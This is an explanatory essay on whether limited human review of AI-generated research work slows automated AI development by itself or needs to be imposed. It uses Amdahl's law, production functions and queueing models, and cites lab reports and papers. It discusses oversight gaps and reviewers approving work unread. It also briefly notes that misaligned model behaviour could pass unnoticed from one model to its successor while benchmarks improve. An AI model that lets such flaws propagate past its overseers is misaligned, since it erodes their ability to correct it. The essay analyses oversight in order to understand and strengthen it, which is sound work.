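# Does limited human oversight slow AI progress by itself, or must the limit be imposed?

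## What is oversight bandwidth, and what do the two views say about it?

Oversight bandwidth is the amount of AI-made work that people can check properly in a given time. It matters more now because AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems, and they produce code and experimental results faster than people can read them. Some observers expect limited oversight to slow AI development without any rule, since a company gains little from work it cannot trust. Others expect competing companies to use unchecked work anyway, and so think the limit must be imposed.

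Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the coding, experiments and analysis that produce better AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four kinds of work: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and collecting the data), running them, and analysing the results. AI can take over any of these partly or wholly, and coding is the most automated so far. Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). When each AI system helps to build a more capable successor, the loop is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this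 loop is starting to operate across the industry.

### From proposal to use

In one step of automated AI research, an AI system proposes something, writes the code for it and runs it. A person, a test or another AI then checks the output, and the lab uses the result.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a group of AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) working on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Their work was scored on a rubric written by people, which ran from the performance of the weak supervisor alone to that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using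 about $18,000 of computing, but their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in production. People still had to assess the value of the work after it had passed the check built into the loop.

A lab can make or skip such a check at four points. The first is merging code. An engineer or an agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to a codebase, and somebody approves it before it joins the shared code. A careful reviewer reads the change and asks what it is for, but a hurried one may approve it unread. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer also reads proposed changes before they merge.

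The lab then decides whether to base its next experiment on a result. This decision is easy to miss because it has no formal approval step. A researcher or agent reads a summary, believes it and moves on. Bodkin and colleagues define the unit of work that deserves a check as something that changes the organisation's products or beliefs. Such a unit may contain hundreds of code changes or agent runs, so a team can approve every piece and still not understand the whole.

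Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Based on that workshop, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. A flaw can then pass from one model into the next before any outsider has seen either, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that rules that take effect at public release miss this.

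Outsiders expect AI models to be scrutinized before public release. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. But some of the strongest models may never be released. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profits in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave a clear opinion, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release.

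A lab releases a model a few times a year but merges code all day, so a shortage of reviewers has the most effect early in development, at steps such as code merges. Nobody outside the lab would notice a missing check at those steps.

### What counts as a check

Verification means establishing that a piece of work is correct and does what its makers intended. A person, a test or another AI can do it. Human review is the narrower case in which a person reads and judges the work before anyone uses it. Unreviewed work is AI-made code, results or models that a lab uses without human review, even if they passed automated tests or another AI checked them.

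*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts them partly by who validates an improvement. In the first kind of system, a person reviews each change. In the second, a machine scores changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide on deployment. In the third, a closed loop, the system validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the papers study the second kind, though outsiders see the most advanced practice only through what the labs choose to publish.

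Chen and colleagues also rank machine checks by strength. Formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, rank highest because they provide guarantees. AI judges that grade other AI output provide none, and a model's unaided opinion of its own work ranks last. Self-improvement has worked best where strong checks exist, as in code and mathematics, and has degraded where they do not. But even a formal verifier only tests work against a criterion that somebody chose, and it cannot determine whether that criterion is still the right one.

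Oversight bandwidth resembles what Chan and colleagues call oversight capacity, the ability to understand the research process and exercise informed control over it. Their term is broader because it includes monitoring tools as well as human labour. They distinguish it from oversight demand, the amount of oversight the process needs, and the oversight gap, the difference between that demand and the oversight that actually takes place. Automation can free researchers from routine coding to spend more time on review, and AI systems leave logs far more detailed than any human colleague's notes. But automation also multiplies the output that needs review, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the ground-level knowledge that helped them spot errors.

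The word "properly" in the definition rules out approval without comprehension, which Bodkin and colleagues consider meaningless. They expect the volume of work to overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces work that experts cannot follow. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that volume. If 10,000 agents each write 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second, they produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand researchers who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week get through some 600 million words a week, or roughly 100 million a day. The agents therefore write about ten thousand times more than the researchers can read. This comparison overstates the difficulty in one respect, because a reviewer doesn't need to read an agent's every intermediate thought. But a reviewer who sees one part in ten thousand depends heavily on the person or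 system that selected it.

### The two views

The automatic-limit view holds that scarce human review slows automated AI research without any rule. In its strongest form, the argument is that research is a chain of steps, and a step that nobody can speed up sets the pace of the whole chain. As AI makes it easier to write code and run experiments, work piles up for the people who have to judge it. Human review becomes the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets the speed of the whole process at a given moment. Adding agents then only lengthens the queue. A lab that skips review builds experiments on errors, wastes expensive computing power and ends up with a worse model, so it has a selfish reason to wait. This reason applies to every lab in every country, so the limit needs no inspectors or treaties.

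The imposed-limit view holds that competing developers will use unreviewed work unless something makes them stop. Its defenders can grant that human review is scarce and valuable, but they argue that a lab is choosing between using unreviewed work now and waiting while a rival goes ahead. If the work is right often enough, the lab does better by using it, since it keeps the gain from speed while much of the harm from a serious failure falls on other people. On this view, scarce review strengthens the incentive to skip it, because a lab gains more by skipping review when the queue is longer.

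The automatic-limit view therefore has to assume both that unverified work is of little use and that labs will wait for review as a result. A critic can accept the first premise and deny the second because, as Chan and colleagues observe, an organisation with the capacity for oversight may forgo it to save money or through negligence.

There is also a gap between the premises, because the first concerns verification of any kind and the second concerns only human review. If tests or AI reviewers verify work well enough for a lab's purposes, the lab can refuse all unverified work without waiting for a person. The survey by Chen and colleagues is good evidence for the first premise but gives little support to the second, since the strongest checks in their ranking are done by machines. How much of the automatic limit remains then depends on how much important research work such checks can't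 cover.

### Who holds which view

Hardly anyone defends the automatic-limit view without qualification. The claims that support it appear mostly in the work of people who go on to doubt its conclusion.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are the clearest example. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) They argue that once AI agents act with broad autonomy, human verification becomes the binding constraint on economic growth, because the cost of automating a task keeps falling while the cost of checking it depends on human time. They also argue that it becomes rational for individual firms to deploy unverified systems. These claims are compatible because verification limits the value people actually get from AI output, while measured activity can far exceed that value as hidden defects accumulate. In *Where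 Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity*, Catalini comes closer to describing an automatic limit. He argues that in fields where answers are hard to check, progress depends entirely on how much people can check.

Favaro and Clark, writing for the Anthropic Institute, the company's body for studying AI's effects on society, describe three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls, which they think unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development while people still choose the directions and judge the results. Here they invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, and they write that human code review has already become a new bottleneck at Anthropic. In the third, AI systems design their own successors, and the pace depends on available computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods.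 People in that future still work on oversight and verification but no longer slow development, which is possible only if machines do the decisive checking or if labs use results before people have finished checking them. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to the second future. The company does not consider the bottleneck there a sufficient safeguard, and says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

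Expert opinion spreads more widely than these two positions. Toner and colleagues found that participants with strong views at the CSET workshop fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other an earlier plateau. The report describes four pictures of what might happen:

- explosion: AI does a growing share of the research, its boost to productivity climbs from perhaps 20% to a thousandfold, and human involvement drops toward zero;
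- fizzle: automation spreads, but each round of research yields too little to power the next;
- Amdahl's law: some activities resist automation and hold the rest to their speed;
- expanding pie: progress keeps demanding new kinds of human contribution.

The Amdahl picture is the closest to the automatic-limit view, but in it progress is limited by work that AI cannot do, such as devising whole research programmes. Work that AI has done but people cannot check is a different obstacle, and it could persist even after AI had mastered every task. Toner and colleagues agree with the imposed-limit view about how companies will behave. They expect competitive pressure to make developers automate as fast as they can, even those who regret the loss of oversight. They also warn that new data may not settle the larger dispute, because each camp can readily explain evidence against its view.

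The researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues rarely named checking as the main obstacle. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five, while two participants said that the hard part of having research ideas was validating them. Participants did describe an early stage in which human oversight holds back AI-assisted research. One professor predicted that in the later stage, when AI runs whole research cycles, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means." The interviews took place in 2025, before the acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer of 2026, so checking may have come up rarely because there was still little to check.

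Several writers think AI's progress or spread is naturally slowed by factors that have little to do with reviewers. Tom Reed, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI can become good at solving problems only through slow and expensive contact with the real world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, see speed limits at each stage between a new AI method and its use across the economy. Their claim is about the spread of AI, not research inside a lab. A mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human review as one of several bottlenecks, along with experimental capacity and secure computing, that can limit progress as output rises. In that model, a research system can keep many people involved and still have its gains contribute strongly to further improvement, provided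 those people evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently.

Those who think the limit must be imposed ask for rules. Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to question researchers about their own projects and halt any project that nobody on the team can explain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei's company reported the bottleneck in code review.

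## How can human review cap the speed of AI research?

Amdahl's law, which Anthropic used to explain its bottleneck in code review, gives a formula for how much faster a research project can go when AI speeds up everything except the checking. Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about programs that run on many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies it to people who work with AI agents. The agents correspond to the processors, and the decisions that need human judgement correspond to the part of a program that extra processors cannot speed up.

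### Amdahl's law

Let *a* be the share of the original working time that AI accelerates, and *k* the number of times faster that this part becomes. The rest of the work, 1 − *a*, takes as long as it did before, so

speedup = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Suppose a project took 100 days, and people spent 20 of them on review. If AI did the other 80 days' work eight times faster, in 10 days, the project would take 30 days, a speedup of 3.3. Review would still take 20 days, but its share of the project's time would grow from a fifth to two thirds. Agents that worked 80 times faster would raise the speedup only to 4.8. Even if AI did its part instantly, the 20 days of review would remain, so the speedup can never pass 5.

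The same arithmetic applies when AI speeds up only a small step. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives the example of a process in which writing the design takes 20% of the time. Making that step 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.235, and making it instantaneous would raise that factor to 1.25.

A computer program's structure determines which part extra processors cannot speed up, but in a lab, managers decide how much of the work people review. The table shows the same 100-day project with only the amount of human review changed.

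| Share of work reviewed | Days of review | Speedup if AI does the rest 8 times faster | Speedup if AI does the rest 80 times faster | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Half | 10 | 5 | 9.1 | 10 |
| None | 0 | 10 | 100 | none |

Without review, the lab's speedup is 10 even though its agents are only 8 times faster, because it has also dropped a fifth of the old work. Skipping review becomes more tempting as agents get faster, because it triples the lab's pace when agents are 8 times faster and multiplies it by 21 when they are 80 times faster. These figures leave out the days a lab would later lose to errors that review would have caught. But they show that the cap from Amdahl's law depends on how much review the lab chooses to do, and a lab with close rivals may choose very little.

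A lab can also review less without lowering its standards if its agents become more reliable. Liang points out that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right. To keep each stretch of work at least 80% likely to be correct, a person has to check about every 22 steps. At 99.9% reliability per step, a check every 223 steps is enough, so a lab could do eight times as much work with slightly fewer checks. At any given reliability, though, the number of checks still grows in proportion to the work. Work that a machine can check, such as code with good tests, is an exception, because the human effort of verifying it may hardly grow. A lab also has to know how reliable its agents are before it can space out the checks, and Liang notes that learning this takes experience in proportion to the work.

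### When AI output cannot replace human effort

Amdahl's law treats research as a fixed sequence of steps. Economists often use a more flexible production function, an equation that relates the inputs of a process to its output. In the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) version, a single number, *s*, measures how easily one input can replace another. When *s* = 0, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. When *s* is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

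Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, use this function to follow a gain at one stage of software production into the next, and estimate *s* at 0.25 from the activity of developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. If the human effort at the next stage stays fixed, their formula is

output gain = (w·k^r + (1 − w))^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

*k* is the factor by which the AI-made input grows, and *w* is the weight of that input, meaning how strongly output depends on it at the start. With *s* = 0.25, *r* is −3. For illustration, this example assumes that the two inputs have equal weight (*w* = 0.5) and that the AI-made input grows eightfold. Then *k^r* is 1/512, the sum in the outer brackets is about 0.501, and output rises by a factor of 1.26, so eight times as much code gives 26% more finished software.

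The cap is hard because *r* is negative. As AI input grows, its term in the formula shrinks towards zero, and only the human term is left. Unlimited AI input would also raise output by 26%, to the nearest whole per cent. Most of that gain comes early, since merely doubling the AI input already gives 21%. If the work then has to pass through a second human stage with the same weights, the 26% shrinks to 10%. The result changes a great deal with *s*:

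| Elasticity *s* | Output with 8 times the AI input | Output with unlimited AI input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.83 | no cap |
| 2 | 3.66 | no cap |

The 26% gain in the CES example is much smaller than the 3.3-fold speedup from Amdahl's law because the CES example holds human effort fixed. In the 100-day project used for Amdahl's law, the time AI frees goes into review, so review can grow to two thirds of the total. Demirer and colleagues call fixed effort a significant simplification, since developers would in practice shift their time.

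A formula by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lets people move. If AI can do a share *a* of research tasks and has unlimited computing power to do them with, human researchers crowd into the tasks that remain, and research output can rise by at most

cap = (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − s))

At *s* = 0 this reduces to 1/(1 − *a*), which is Amdahl's cap. If people keep 20% of the tasks, the cap is 5 at *s* = 0, 8.5 at *s* = 0.25, and 62 at *s* = 0.61, the value Tadepalli adopts from an economic model by the research group Epoch AI. Tadepalli considers values from 0 to 0.83 because published estimates for AI research vary that widely. The cap for the same 20% could therefore be low, or so high that a lab would hit some other obstacle first.

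Evidence from inside a lab suggests a looser cap than an *s* of 0.25 implies. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, argues that this could not have happened under a rigid cap. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and *s* were 0, even instant coding would only have doubled their code output, because the rest of their work could not have kept up with more. Kwa infers that *s* is at least 0.5, and that coding agents have probably more than doubled what a researcher there gets done. Others at METR disagree with the modelling.

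Kwa's inference depends on the new code being worth about as much as the old, and on researchers dividing their time in the way that most helps the research. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Engineers may also have merged more code partly by reading less of it, in which case the count could have risen eightfold even if the amount of properly reviewed code had hit a hard limit. Kwa's *s* compares coding with everything else a researcher does, and the estimate by Demirer and colleagues compares code with the human effort at the next stage, so neither isolates review at an AI lab.

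Tadepalli's larger point is that the human share shrinks as AI improves. Tadepalli examines whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of computing power. This would require AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough and to get more research out of each unit of computing. The condition on human tasks holds in 85% of simulations and is the only obstacle in 7%, while the condition on efficiency holds in 56%. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, likewise find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

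The effect of oversight depends largely on what counts as a human task. Tadepalli estimates the human share from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, so a task that AI does well counts as automated even if people still insist on checking it. Better models leave fewer tasks that only people can do, but they do not by themselves reduce the review that a lab keeps out of caution or because a rule requires it.

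### The queue

The caps so far describe the pace at which a process settles. Before it settles, work piles up in front of the reviewers. If *n* changes arrive each day, each needs *m* hours of a reviewer's time, and *C* hours of review are available per day, the reviewers' load is *u* = *nm*/*C*. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory that the average wait is proportional to *u*/(1 − *u*). That factor is 1 when reviewers are busy half the time, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Once *u* reaches 1, waiting times grow without limit.

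Suppose a team receives 10 changes a day and can review 12. If agents raise the inflow eightfold, to 80, the backlog grows by 68 changes a day. After 20 working days it stands at 1,360, or 113 days of reviewing. Ronacher (2026) reports in *The Final Bottleneck* that the open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 pull requests open in February 2026, and adds that many requests in such a backlog can never merge because the surrounding code has changed. The backlog keeps growing until somebody limits the inflow, adds reviewers or lowers the standard.

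People who think the limit is automatic expect throttling, in which developers reduce the amount of work that needs human review. Ronacher gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests unless they come from trusted contributors. An AI lab could similarly run fewer agents or give them work that needs less checking.

Adding reviewers helps for a while. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) shows that if the load grows by a fixed percentage each year, extra capacity only postpones the overload. At 30% growth a year, doubling capacity delays it by 2.6 years, and a one-time 95% cut in the load delays it by 11.4 years. AI labs have much less time. By Kwa's account, code merged per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. If the review load kept growing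 at that rate, doubling the number of reviewers would delay overload by 3.6 months, and an automated reviewer that permanently took over 95% of the load would delay it by a little over 15 months. Naito writes about institutions such as patent offices, which cannot control how many applications they receive, but a lab decides how many agents it runs, so it could limit its review load far more easily if it wanted to.

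The standard can also slip without anyone deciding to lower it. In the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, each minute that a reviewer spends on one draft delays every other draft in the queue. A sensible reviewer therefore checks a draft only if its risk of error exceeds a threshold:

threshold = cost of a minute's delay / (effectiveness of review × cost of a missed error)

When the queue is longer, delay does more harm, so reviewers accept a higher risk of error before they decide to read a draft, and more drafts go through unread. In one simulation, riskier drafts became more common and this threshold rose from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers then approved, without reading, drafts that they thought had almost a one-in-three chance of being wrong, even though there were more errors to catch.

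When reviewers miss errors, the same people have to repair them later. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes a person an hour by hand. With AI, a reviewer spends half an hour on the draft, and 15% of drafts later need repairs that average about 2.3 hours. That comes to 0.85 hours of human time per task, so the team can clear only 18% more tasks, even though drafting takes almost no human effort. AI relieves an overloaded team only if review and repair together take less human time than doing the job by hand. It can also lengthen the queue while saving time on average, because a few long repairs delay every task behind them. With these numbers, that happens whenever the manual team would have been busy less than about 76% of the time.

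### What the formulas leave out

Research steps overlap, but Amdahl's law assumes that they follow one another. If a training run takes three weeks and people can review the code for the next one in the meantime, review adds no delay. *Between Spark and Silicon* makes the converse point that a faster generator saves no time if its output was already waiting for a reviewer. Research takes as long as its longest chain of steps that have to wait for each other, so review slows it only when it is part of that chain.

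Computing power is another limit. Kwa cites a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, in which the pace of AI research depends on the speed of labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by computing power raised to 0.45. Under this rule, if computing power is fixed, dropping all review from the 100-day project makes labour three times faster, from 3.3 to 10, but research only 1.8 times faster. A shortage of chips therefore reduces what a lab gains by skipping review. It also makes a slowdown hard to interpret, since a lab short of both chips and reviewers might blame either.

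A third limit concerns how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an Epoch AI report, starts from the fact that two teams who make the same discovery have achieved no more than one. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the problem into different tasks and put the results back together. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test each improvement before they can start on the next. Trammell therefore adds to the usual growth model a ceiling on the research effort that can be useful at any one time, and asks how fast better tools raise it. There are three cases:

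- if the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, it makes no difference, and the explosion that standard models predict goes ahead;
- if it rises more slowly than that supply but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later;
- if it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

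Two things lower the ceiling in AI research. First, some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once without making any single experiment shorter. Second, a million AI researchers need to avoid repeating each other's work and to learn from each other's results. AI systems have an advantage here because copies can start with identical knowledge and share everything they record. But copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, so they explore fewer directions than a varied human team would. Trammell considers how fast the ceiling rises an open question that hardly anyone has studied, and suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem to see when extra agents stop helping.

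If a lab dropped human review, it would still face limits on chips and coordination. Those limits could slow its AI research without making it better supervised, because the work would reach users and later models without a person reading it.

The most important omission in Demirer and colleagues' model is the possibility that unreviewed work gets used. The model counts AI output only up to the amount that people have reviewed, so a team that can review 12 of 80 changes a day gains nothing from the other 68. If unreviewed changes were instead worth, on average, a tenth as much as reviewed ones, merging all 68 would raise the team's output by more than half. If they did more harm than good on average, merging them would lower output, and the team would have its own reason to wait for the reviewers.

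## Why might a lab be unable to use work it cannot check?

People who expect scarce human review to slow AI research by itself argue that unreviewed work does a lab more harm than good. Valuable ideas are rare and hard to tell from worthless ones, errors spread into later work, failed training runs waste scarce computing power, and AI systems judge their own new ideas badly. The main reply is that much of AI research can be scored automatically, so a lab can find out whether something worked without anyone reading it.

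### Finding the rare success

Catalini compares ideas that combine distant fields to lottery tickets, because most fail and a few are extremely valuable. If nobody can tell which ideas will succeed, each is worth only the average value of them all, which he puts at almost nothing.

Suppose that one idea in 1,000 would be worth $10 million to a lab and the others nothing, and that building any idea into a model costs $20,000. Building all 1,000 would cost $20 million and return $10 million, so a lab that can't tell good ideas from bad ones should build none of them. But a crude automatic test could be enough. If it passed 90% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones, about 51 would get through. Fewer than one in 50 of those would be good, yet building them all would cost about $1 million for an expected return of $9 million. So the argument that a lab can't use work it can't check is strong only where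 the lab lacks even a crude test, or where trying an idea costs so much that building just the ones that pass would still lose money.

Whether a lab can use unchecked work also depends on how rare success is. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) places discoveries on a narrow frontier of conjectures, beyond which nearly everything is false. If a share *γ* of a model's statements on that frontier are true, the model makes *γ*/(1 − *γ*) discoveries for each falsehood. At 2%, that is one discovery for every 49 falsehoods, and at 20%, one for every four. Routine engineering is far from that frontier. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its Claude models succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks its staff gave them, as judged by another copy of Claude. Even if that judge was generous, the average value of such work is well above zero without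 checking.

Catalini limits the argument to fields where checking is slow or expensive. As a counterexample, he cites a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved it in 2026 with tools from algebraic number theory, a field with no obvious connection to the problem. He calls such distant combinations lottery tickets, and mathematicians could use this one at once because they could check the proof.

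### Errors that later work inherits

Catalini calls unverified output that later ideas rest on "idea debt". *NOVA* (2026) describes the danger more precisely, using a mathematical model of AI systems that search for new knowledge. In the model, a system proposes candidates and keeps those that a verifier accepts. If the verifier rejects a valid result, discovery slows down, but the system can propose the result again. If it accepts a false one, the error stays in the store of knowledge. In the model, the system is guaranteed to eventually find every valid result within its reach only if the verifier never accepts a false one.

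No lab has such a verifier, so the practical question is how long an error survives. Suppose a training method includes 64 unreviewed changes, one of which makes the model worse. Engineers can find it in six tests by removing half of the changes, testing again, and repeating with whichever half contains the fault. An error that lowers a measured score is therefore fairly easy to trace if each test takes little time and compute.

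Errors that falsely raise a score, or that affect something nobody measures, last longer. For example, Anthropic says in its account of recursive self-improvement that the rare misaligned behaviour of today's models, which departs from what their developers intend, could become more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors. A lab could pass such a flaw from one model to the next while every benchmark improved. Compounding errors are therefore less likely to slow a lab automatically, because the errors most likely to accumulate are the ones that don't slow it down.

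### Staking a training run on an untrusted result

A lab can run thousands of small experiments but only a few large training runs. Suppose that an unreviewed change would save 20% of the cost of a large run if it works and ruin the run if it fails. The lab gains on average only if the chance of success is above 83%. Few unexamined results deserve that much confidence, and a lab short of chips can't easily repeat a ruined run.

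A lab needs much less confidence in a change if its engineers can detect failure early. If they notice a failure a tenth of the way through the run and stop, the change is worth trying at any chance of success above one in three. Labs can also try a change on a small model first. Neither precaution requires anyone to read the code. A lab still needs some reason to trust a result before it commits its chips, but a successful small trial can be enough, as long as small models predict how large ones will behave.

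### A loop that grades its own ideas

Some ideas are too expensive to try, so a system has to predict which of them would work. It often does this with a learned evaluator, a model trained on past results to score new proposals. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, in *The Novelty Ceiling*, prove that such an evaluator gives no reliable signal about hypotheses beyond a certain distance from its training data, called the novelty ceiling.

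The proof uses probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, which gives guarantees about how well a rule learned from examples will do on new cases. The ceiling is set by the diameter of the training data, which is the distance between its most different examples, and the VC dimension of the evaluator. The VC dimension measures the evaluator's flexibility as the largest number of examples that its possible rules could label in every combination. A bigger model or a longer run does not raise the ceiling. Without human help, the loop settles into producing hypotheses below it, at a rate proportional to 1/*T* after *T* rounds.

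Karuturi and colleagues also derive a minimum oversight rate, *r\**, the share of hypotheses that a human expert must judge to sustain a chosen rate of genuinely new discoveries. This is the closest thing in the literature to a mathematical statement of the view that limited oversight slows progress by itself. If *r\** is 1% and a lab's experts can judge 50 hypotheses a day, the lab can usefully handle 5,000 a day, however many more its agents produce.

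However, *r\** falls exponentially as people add varied starting examples, which Karuturi and colleagues call diversity seeds. If each seed halved *r\**, ten would cut it by a factor of about 1,000, and the same 50 expert judgements would support a loop about 1,000 times larger. Experts also achieve more when they review the most novel hypotheses than when they review a random sample or the ones the evaluator is unsure of.

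In two experiments, one on recovering physics equations from data and one on predicting which drugs act on which biological targets, the observed ceiling was within 8% of the one calculated from the theory. Neither experiment involved AI research, where a lab can often test an idea and measure the outcome instead of relying on a prediction. Testing also produces new data, which can add to what the evaluator knows. The ceiling matters most before testing, when a lab has to choose which of many ideas to test.

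Evidence from other sciences suggests that AI is weak at choosing among research ideas but can learn from people. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Automated judges agreed only weakly with these experts. But a fairly small model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. Past human judgements can evidently replace some new ones, at least for familiar kinds of ideas.

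Novelty is limited by what a system can generate as well as by what it can verify. In *NOVA*, a system working alone can never find results that its generator cannot produce, even with a perfect verifier. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) covers a study of 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories whose research was rigorous but less original than people's. Anthropic doubts that this would hold back AI research much. It argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a lab could make a great deal of progress without reaching the limit on novelty.

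### Work that comes with a score

Catalini sorts fields by the distance between the ideas AI can combine and by how easily someone can check the result. He expects the fastest gains where the ideas are far apart and the results are easy to check. His purest example is AI research itself, which he calls "instantly benchmarked, self-grading". So although he makes the strongest case for verification as a limit, he exempts AI research from it.

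A test that Anthropic runs on each new model shows what he means. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and repeatedly rewrites and times it, trying to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These multiples depend on how inefficient the original code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as the speedup of real training. The comparisons between models, and with the human, are more reliable. Human review does not limit this work, because the correctness checks and running time show whether a change was good.

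People who work with AI on such tasks also speed up. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script (code that adapts an existing model) run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

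Training itself has a score. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then measure its loss on text that it has not seen:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and each *p* is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A computer can calculate perplexity for any model, whether a person or an AI designed it.

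Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published such a record for OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, to encourage developers to adopt a common measure of progress. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), writing for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity, or loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

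This acceleration came while code review was already a bottleneck at Anthropic, so a queue of unread code doesn't necessarily slow progress on the measure that developers watch most closely. But the record doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI researchers and how much from more computing power or better data. A model can also become much better at predicting OpenAI's code without improving at the things its developers would want a reviewer to look for.

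### When the score misleads

Anthropic's project on weak supervision was also scored work. Agents closed 97% of a performance gap, and two human researchers closed 23%. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-sized models. The score was accurate for the small models in the experiment, but someone still had to ask whether it meant anything for large ones. The argument about scarce computing is strong here, because the only conclusive test of a result that may not scale takes a lot of computing.

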